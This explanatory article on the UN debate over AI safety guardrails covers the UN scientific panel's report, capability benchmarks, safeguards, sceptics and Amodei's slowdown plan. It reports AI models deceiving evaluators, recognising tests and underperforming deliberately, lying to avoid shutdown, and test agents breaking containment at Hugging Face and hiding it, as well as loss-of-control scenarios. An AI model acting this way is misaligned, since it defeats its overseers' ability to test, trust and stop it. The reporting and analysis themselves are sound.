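# Can AI models outpace safety controls without international guardrails? The arguments in the UN debate

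## What is being claimed, and where in the UN it is argued

The central claim in the United Nations (UN) debate about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI systems can do. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made this claim on 23 November 2026 at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, citing a scientific panel that the UN created in 2025. "Its first report shows that AI guardrails are trailing capabilities," he said, as quoted in Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. In the same speech, he asked governments for comparable ways to assess AI systems and for an exchange of information about serious incidents.

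Between the observation and the request lie some steps that a listener can accept or refuse one at a time. They come to three claims:

1. The abilities of the most advanced AI systems are growing faster than the controls that keep those systems safe.
2. Companies acting alone, and states acting alone, cannot close that gap.
3. An agreement between states could close it.

Guterres makes all three claims. On the gap, he told reporters in Barbados that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He means this as a rule for developers, and he relies on the panel for evidence that they are breaking it. On acting alone, he had argued at a press conference in September that isolated voluntary pauses, which nobody can verify, will not solve the problem. *UN chief calls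 for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also reports him saying that governments have the first duty to protect their citizens, but that the risks do not stop at borders. The day after the summit, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, leading towards a framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

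Agreements can differ greatly in strength, so anyone who thinks one could close the gap needs to say which kind they mean. Guterres wants a legally binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. For advanced civilian models he has asked for something looser, which his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described as "not a treaty" and "not regulation" in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

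Someone can accept that AI is outpacing safety controls and still oppose an international agreement. A defence ministry official, for example, might read the test results and agree that models are improving faster than anyone's means of controlling them. She might still oppose an agreement because she doubts that inspectors could tell what a foreign data centre is training, and so expects it to hold back the states that comply and reward those that cheat. More evidence about the speed of AI will not change her mind. It may even strengthen her opposition, since the more powerful the technology, the worse it would be to fall behind a state that cheats. Verification, meaning ways for one party to an agreement to check that another is keeping it, could persuade her. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who favours international agreements and now co-chairs the UN's panel, acknowledged to the Security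 Council in September 2025 that countries may not trust each other, so agreements need to be verifiable. His speech is in the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

The United States government takes a different position. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, told the Council in September 2026 that American action was enough to "keep the frontier moving safely and responsibly", according to News' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026). He rejected global governance and did not concede that AI models are outpacing safety controls.

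Some of the confusion in this debate arises because "guardrails" has two meanings. When Guterres said in Barbados that guardrails trail capabilities, he meant the safeguards on AI systems. The "international guardrails" he calls for are rules, standards or limits agreed between states, binding or not. A listener who misses the difference may think that a shortage of safeguards is enough to prove that international agreements are needed.

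Accounts of what AI is outpacing also vary. In December 2024 Guterres said that its growth was outpacing "our ability to govern it". In September 2026 he passed on warnings from developers that it was racing ahead of our understanding of the risks, and in November he told the Council that it was reshaping societies faster than institutions could adapt. These are different gaps, because developers can keep a technology safe even when legislation is years behind, and good laws don't guarantee that anyone knows how to control it.

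### Models, agents and the controls on them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. Few organisations can build a frontier model. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres said a few companies and a few countries hold the necessary computing power, data and talent.

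An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code terminal. A chatbot asked how to repair a fault in a payment system gives advice. An agent given the same request can open the code, change it, run it, read the error message and try again, perhaps for hours. Guterres was referring to this when he said in July 2026 that AI systems were "writing code, acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight". The difference matters for safety because a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent may already have acted on its mistake by the time a person sees it.

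Safety controls, or safeguards, are the measures a developer takes to keep a model safe. Developers use them in layers, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

The first layer of safety controls is training. After a model has learned from a very large body of text and other data, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. This is meant to prevent harmful behaviour at its source. According to Bengio, there is no scientific guarantee that it will. He told the Council in 2025 that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people".

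Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves, usually before release. It should prevent a developer from releasing a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, complicates this. In *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN News report of July 2026, Johnson quotes Bengio on "highly concerning" tests in which frontier models could deceive people and tell when they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do afterwards.

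Monitoring means that people and software watch a model's actions once it is in use and interrupt it to stop harm that the tests did not predict. Containment means running a model inside a closed computing environment, often called a sandbox, with few or no routes to the internet. This should keep an agent that goes wrong from reaching other people's computers. Access limits determine who may use a model and which of its abilities they get. They are meant to keep abilities such as advanced hacking away from criminals while still letting a vetted security firm use them.

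Finally, some companies have written policies with capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability at which stricter duties begin. A policy might require tighter security once a model can give real help to somebody building a biological weapon. This should prevent a company from relying on old precautions for a much more dangerous product. But the company itself writes the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can revise it when it becomes inconvenient. Much of the argument that companies cannot close the gap alone rests on this weakness.

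The layers also depend on one another. A threshold is useless if the evaluation fails to detect that a model has crossed it, and containment matters most when training has failed. "Guardrails are trailing" could therefore mean that a sandbox has a flaw competent engineers can fix, or that nobody has a reliable method of training, which is an open scientific problem. An international agreement could require every developer to use existing controls but could not supply ones that nobody has invented, although it might fund the research or slow development while researchers look for them.

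Bengio worries most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. He presented this to the Council as a possibility to plan for even if its probability is small. This claim is more modest than a prediction of disaster, and harder to refute.

### What each UN body can do

The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. It is the only UN body in this debate that can bind all member states, including those that disagree. A binding decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The United States and China lead in building frontier models, so a binding limit would affect their companies most, and either country could veto it.

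Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, so a large majority can show what most governments want but cannot oblige developers to do anything. The Assembly can also create new bodies and give states a place to negotiate a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, has 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity, for three-year terms according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it the task of synthesising existing research in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means the experts may describe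 a problem but may not tell governments which policy to adopt. Their authority can support the claim that capability is outrunning controls, but not Guterres's further claim that an international agreement is the answer, which is his own view.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss cooperation and compare practices. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. It has no power to make rules, but it has wide reach. According to allAfrica, Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

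The Panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. This restriction is awkward because, as Guterres told the Geneva meeting, the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield. Military uses belong more naturally to the Security Council, so the UN has separated its regular scientific advice on AI from the one body that can give orders.

### The debate before 2026

Guterres raised AI in 2017, in his first address to the opening of the General Assembly. By his count, only two other leaders mentioned it that year. According to Gill, 135 leaders mentioned it in 2026.

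The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, in the chair. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the briefers. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report, describes a fairly cooperative discussion. China supported a central coordinating role for the UN and warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse". The American delegate said countries needed to work together on the risks to human rights. Russia was sceptical that the Council was the right forum, and thought experts should first spend some years on the question in specialised bodies.

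At the 2023 meeting, Guterres backed calls for a new UN body and suggested three very different models for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research. The UN eventually created something like the climate panel, with an annual discussion and no inspectors.

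In September 2024, world leaders at a UN summit in New York adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. It committed states to setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and left the details to later negotiation. Guterres told the summit that new technologies including AI were developing "without governance or guardrails" (*Three Landmark Agreements ‘a Step-Change' towards More Effective, Inclusive, Networked Multilateralism*).

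In December 2024 the United States convened the Council's next meeting on AI, with Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, presiding. Guterres warned that "every moment of delay in establishing international guardrails increases the risk for us all". The next speaker, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed an existential risk, or even much more of a threat than search engines and textbooks; the transcript is in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024). He limited this claim to current systems, which he argued could not really reason or plan, and he expected later ones to match and then surpass human intellect. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what a prominent sceptic thought in 2024, but it does not establish whether controls are keeping up with the agents of 2026.

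CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes how the General Assembly worked out the details of the two new bodies over several months in 2025. The Assembly adopted them in resolution 79/325 on 26 August. UN General Assembly records show that the resolution passed without a vote. This means that no state objected strongly enough to force one, but it does not show that all of them were enthusiastic.

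Four weeks later, on 24 September 2025, the Council met again under the presidency of South Korea. Donald Trump had succeeded Joe Biden as US president since the December meeting, and the American tone had changed. According to the UN's summary, the United States representative said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. China's position changed much less, and its vice-minister again asked for a consensus on global governance. Other states pressed for more than discussion. Panama wanted an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone wanted global governance to restrain the power of "a few countries and private companies".

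The expert testimony also sounded more alarming than before. Bengio told the same meeting that, if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. The contrast with LeCun is weak evidence of change, since different presidencies organised the two meetings and the two men have disagreed for years. The American shift is firmer evidence because it came from a government with a veto. The open dispute in 2023 was over whether the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI, but by the autumn of 2025 the United States, home to the leading AI companies, was disputing whether any international body should govern it.

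## The UN scientific panel's finding that safeguards trail capabilities

When Guterres said in Bridgetown that guardrails were trailing capabilities, he was relying on a report that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released on 1 July 2026. The Panel called the report preliminary. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the Panel with Bengio, said at the launch that members took up their seats in February, wrote the text in only about a month and a half, and used figures that run through May, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The first full report is due in 2027.

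The report contains what the Panel's members could broadly agree on, and no member had to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because forty people who must agree tend to move towards the centre and drop claims they cannot defend. That is a fair reason to doubt that the report exaggerates, but a weaker reason to think it is right, since reviewers can agree and still be wrong if the studies they all rely on are flawed. The physicists, doctors and economists on the Panel presumably also relied on the specialists for much of the material on controlling AI.

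Bengio said at the launch that the Panel makes no recommendations because its work would become politicised if scientists told governments what to do, citing the wrangling over summaries of climate science as a warning. When a reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, he declined to answer on the same grounds. Some passages still come close to recommendations. The Panel describes a UN-based platform for dialogue as "one promising option" and suggests that coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reported these passages as a call for international cooperation and common standards. A government that opposes global governance could reasonably object to them, but the Panel's measurements do not depend on them.

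### How fast capability is growing

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. According to the Panel, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the best models rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, they rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

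AI scores in mathematics have risen further since then. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, up from a best score of about 5% when that tier opened in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Panel's 88% predates that correction, so it is less exact than it looks, although a wrong answer key usually lowers scores.

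Exam scores are a poor measure of agents, which work through long tasks and have to recover from their own mistakes. The Panel measures agents by their time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gathers tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes.

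The Panel puts the doubling time of this measure at four to seven months, because the measure doubled every 6.6 months on the earlier trend and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present set of tasks. METR also said its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, were not robust. The estimates for the newest models, which matter most to anyone drafting rules now, are therefore the least certain.

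The doubling time makes a large difference to a negotiation. If task length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d*. Suppose that states need 12 months to agree on a framework:

- With a doubling every four months there are three doublings, and task length grows 8 times. A model that could manage a 16-hour task at the start could manage one of 128 hours at the end, or about 16 working days.
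- With a doubling every seven months there are about 1.7 doublings, and task length grows about 3.3 times. The same model's successor could manage roughly 53 hours, or between six and seven working days.

Twelve months is optimistic by the UN's record. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to set up the Panel, and it published its first report about 21 months later. Over 21 months, the slower rate gives an eightfold increase and the faster one about a 38-fold increase. At either rate, rules that name particular abilities would need a revision procedure.

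However, task length does not measure danger. An agent that can do a week's worth of human work on accounting software may be harmless, while a model that gives a malicious user the right answer in one minute may be dangerous. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and tests of success, which much real work lacks. The calculation shows how far one kind of ability might advance during a negotiation if the trend holds, but not how much risk would come with it.

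Ressa told reporters that the pace was accelerating, but growth in capability seems to have stepped up in 2024 and then stayed fast and fairly steady. The Panel's report charts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 tests into one score. The best score rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI (September 2026) put growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Guterres's argument depends on capability growing faster than the controls, whether or not that growth is accelerating.

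### Why measurement lags behind

The Panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than "the ability to measure or govern them". The Panel gives six reasons why measurement is falling behind.

The most political of them is that developers hold the safety data. Companies design most of the methods for testing their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share, plus some disclosures the law requires. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on the goodwill of developers. Even when a company is honest, outsiders may be unable to confirm it.

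Tests also become less useful over time. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may learn them during training and then score well without being able to solve similar problems, so test designers increasingly keep their questions private. Other tests have become too easy. When the two best models both score 98%, nobody can tell from the scores whether one is slightly better than the other or vastly better.

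When a model has memorised a test, it looks more capable than it is, which makes the gap between capability and control look wider. A saturated test hides further improvement, so it makes the gap look narrower. These flaws make the figures an unreliable basis for decisions, but they don't show that capability is higher than the figures suggest.

Two more reasons concern how models behave. The Panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities, and cites models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Much of this evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers set up situations to elicit misbehavior, so it shows that deception is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use. In a separate brief published by United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board warned that deception could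 lead to loss of control.

Evaluation awareness makes deception harder to catch. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network. If the model recognises the test, it could deliberately do badly, whether or not a person told it to, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it cannot break in. Running more tests, the usual remedy, does not help much if the model recognises those too.

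The Panel's sixth reason is that marking a single answer is not enough to evaluate an agent, whose behaviour depends on the passwords it holds, the websites it reads and the other agents it meets. The Panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including tools and users, not just the model. Testing one agent at a time also misses what several may do together, such as colluding or interfering with one another.

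The Panel describes three responses to these problems. Dynamic tests give a model a task in a changing environment, so memorised answers are little use and designers can keep raising the difficulty. These tests cost far more to build than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for them. Interpretability research tries to find out what is going on inside a model. Researchers may read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, although this helps only if the written reasoning matches what the model is really doing. They can also train a second program to detect signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity, but outsiders would need much deeper access than companies usually give.

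The remaining response is continuous measurement of how a system behaves after release. Developers can share anonymised patterns of use, and users and companies can report incidents. European Union law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep incident databases. But there is no common standard for analysing usage without invading privacy, and the maker of a downloadable model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers.

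Better tests would deal with memorisation and saturation, and developing them would mostly take money. Deception and evaluation awareness are open scientific problems. Developers control the safety data, but any state with jurisdiction over a company could pass a law requiring access. The Panel's six reasons therefore support the claim that measurement is behind, but only some support the further claim that states must act together.

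### The evidence dilemma

Slow measurement and fast development produce what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, the chance to act on it may have passed. At the launch, Bengio said that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes a year or two, and that the models improve in the meantime. Policymakers who read the finished study therefore learn about the effects of products that companies have already replaced.

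Ressa said that policy fails "when it waits for evidence, and it fails when it acts without it". The second risk gets less attention in the UN debate. Anyone could use the dilemma to demand precautions against any fast-moving technology, and a rule written too early may burden the wrong companies or fix a poor test in law for years. The Panel responds that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible". If so, the case for acting early is strongest where the harm would be permanent and the measure is easy to undo. Incident reporting is easier to undo than a ban.

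Bengio described the uncertainty similarly. He told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, while others expect the exponential trend to continue. He saw no evidence of a plateau but said companies' progress could stall the next month. He wants governments to make choices that would work in either case, and he thinks they are unprepared for the faster one.

### The September brief and the International AI Safety Report

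On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an unedited advance version of its first thematic brief. The brief is about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to loss of control. An agent must have a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it do so. He said all three had come together in a real system.

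The Panel interprets the incident in two ways. The milder interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. If the more serious interpretation is right, speeding up work on existing safeguards may not be enough, because an agent that understands a safeguard can plan around it.

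Others dispute that the agents had goals of their own. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents broke out of their containment to serve the goal they had been given, and calls this obedience. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) complain that the words "misaligned" and "rogue" draw investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the decisions of designers and managers. They criticise the language of the companies and the official inquiries, but the Panel uses "misaligned" too. The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Governments can correct careless management with legal duties and penalties, whereas a fault in the training methods needs research that may take years.

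How alarming the Panel's conclusion sounds also depends on its definition of loss of control, a situation in which humans cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" sets a fairly low bar, and an episode that people eventually ended could still meet it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was using the term in this sense, rather than to mean a permanent loss of control, when he said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. On the page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that it does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control. It also does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

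The second claim in the UN debate is that nobody can close the gap alone. The brief's most useful point here is the modest observation that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A company may dismiss one strange failure as a fluke, but it may recognise a pattern if it compares notes with four others. This is a good argument for sharing information across borders but a much weaker one for common limits on what companies may build. According to El Balad, Guterres welcomed the brief and invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the Panel's work. Those experts have access to much of the data that the Panel lacks.

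*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), published in February, had already reached a similar view of testing. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. At a discussion of the report that month, Bengio highlighted the rise of agents that run for long periods with access to credentials and the internet, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

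The two reviews should not be treated as independent. Bengio led the first and co-chairs the second, Balaraman Ravindran worked on both, and the reviewers drew on the same field of research. Still, their agreement shows that the Panel's finding is not unique to the UN.

### Are the controls improving too?

Showing that safeguards trail capabilities requires measuring both. The Panel has trend data for capabilities but not for safeguards, and nobody has a common unit for comparing the two. On safeguards, it mostly reports what is missing, such as reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but their users rarely measure whether they work. All of this could be true even if safeguards were improving quickly from a low base. In its launch statement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) nevertheless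 warned that current safeguards "cannot keep pace", which is a stronger claim than saying their effectiveness is rarely measured, and harder to establish.

There is some evidence that safeguards are improving. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the later model, roughly 40 times as long. Task length that doubles every four months grows only 2.8 times in six months. A simple comparison of the two figures would suggest that safeguards are improving much faster than capabilities.

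Hours of expert effort and hours of human working time measure different things, so comparing them directly would be a mistake. The Institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested. Its figure covers only one danger and two models, and a determined group might well put in seven hours of effort. Still, the trend suggests that safeguards are improving along with models. A particular protection can get much stronger when a developer works on it.

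AI also helps defenders directly. The Panel reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with help from advanced models, they fixed 423. Another model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that people had missed for 27 years. These repairs reduce the harm a misused model can do, but they don't make the model easier to control. The same ability helps attackers find unrepaired flaws, which is why developers have restricted who can use some of these models.

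Safeguards have improved least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates the makers' ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none", since users can retrain them for malicious purposes and nobody can recall a copy. For closed models, it rates that ability as the highest available but "currently insufficient". The encouraging British result therefore does not carry over to models outside a developer's control. On present evidence, nobody can show that safeguards are adequate for the most capable agents, though it is less certain whether they are falling further behind each year.

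### What the sceptics dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI methods are improving quickly, but distinguish this from building useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. Hospitals, banks and factories have to change their procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect, and this takes decades. Society therefore has more time to adapt than test scores suggest. They also doubt that safety is a property of a model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so some of the best defences are outside the model, in email filters and banking controls.

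Some of the Panel's own evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It notes that factories had electricity for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, and that Danish data show almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages. Its advice to evaluate whole systems is also close to their view of safety. But the Panel also points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that asking a chatbot for a recipe differs from reorganising a hospital around it, which seems right.

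Their argument is weaker where harm does not depend on wide adoption. Criminal groups can use a new model without waiting for a regulator's approval. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gave no protection against them. Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with effects on jobs and public services, but much less time to deal with cyberattacks or accidents inside a laboratory.

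Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has a different objection. He has argued for years that language models remain unreliable, and in September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). A time horizon set at 50% success supports his point, since few employers would accept work that was wrong half the time. The Panel also lists reliability among AI's remaining limitations.

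Reliability has been improving, however. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months. Tasks at this stricter standard are shorter, but their length is growing at a similar rate. Unreliable systems can also be dangerous. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once, and an agent that misunderstands its instructions can do damage without being very capable. Unreliability is more reassuring about long, elaborate schemes, because one early mistake could expose them.

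## AI systems that help build AI, and the call to slow down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the rate at which AI models improve is changing, because AI now does part of the work of building AI. He made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He repeated his warning to the Security Council eleven days later.

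### Why Amodei wants to buy time

The first of Amodei's two reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same. He says this is starting to happen across the industry, and that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He thinks that unchecked self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

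This reasoning depends on AI speeding up some parts of development more than others. Suppose a new model takes six months, with four months of coding and experiments followed by two months of human testing. If AI makes the first part four times as fast, it takes one month. Testing still takes two, so its share of the schedule grows from one third to two thirds. A company that keeps its full testing period now produces a model every three months, and a company that skips testing produces one every month. Human testing slows progress only while companies are willing to wait for it, and competition gives them a reason not to. Something similar has already happened with code at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

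His second reason is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as his own judgement.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone competently or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two spent making models reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the risk. His case depends on companies using the delay for additional safety research,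 because otherwise the delay would only postpone the problem.

### The three steps, and the employees' letter

Amodei does not ask companies to stop training models. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators a permanent place inside it, with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
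2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says that some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

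Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because a company or state that agrees to slow down needs a way to know that its rivals have slowed down too.

International agreement therefore comes last in Amodei's plan, whereas Guterres puts it at the centre. Amodei also wants to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese negotiator might well object to accepting limits from a country that is also trying to hold China back.

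Several of Amodei's competitors supported him. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is much weaker than what Amodei wants, because a company could keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

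The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, were hostile to the proposal. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it, but that President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly.

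Some American politicians thought Amodei had asked for too little. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). His colleague Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future. Lieu's question is a good one because an evaluator can only report a dangerous agent, and someone still has to be able to stop it.

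Amodei took his title from a letter that employees of the leading AI companies had published on 28 July. In it, they ask the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at the start, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Simon Willison described it on his weblog. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence.

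The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the letter's signatories want a way to slow AI development in place before it is needed, and that they argue no single company or country can slow it alone. They do not ask for a pause. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems doubt their employers can restrain themselves, but it doesn't show how fast AI is improving.

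Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. This supports the second claim in the UN debate, that companies acting alone cannot close the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had reached the same view in June, when it said it would favour a pause only if well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. But Congress could bind all the American companies at once without a treaty, so the case for international rules depends on how close the foreign competitors are.

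### When improvement feeds on itself

AI can help build better AI without setting off a runaway process. A runaway process requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement as a condition that researchers can try to measure.

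They start with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Suppose that efficiency improves by 1%, while the number of researchers and computers stays the same. If the flow of new improvements then rises by more than 1%, progress speeds up by its own force. If it rises by less, growth slows unless companies keep adding people or computers. There are two routes by which today's efficiency affects the flow of improvements, and the condition adds them together:

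*direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1*
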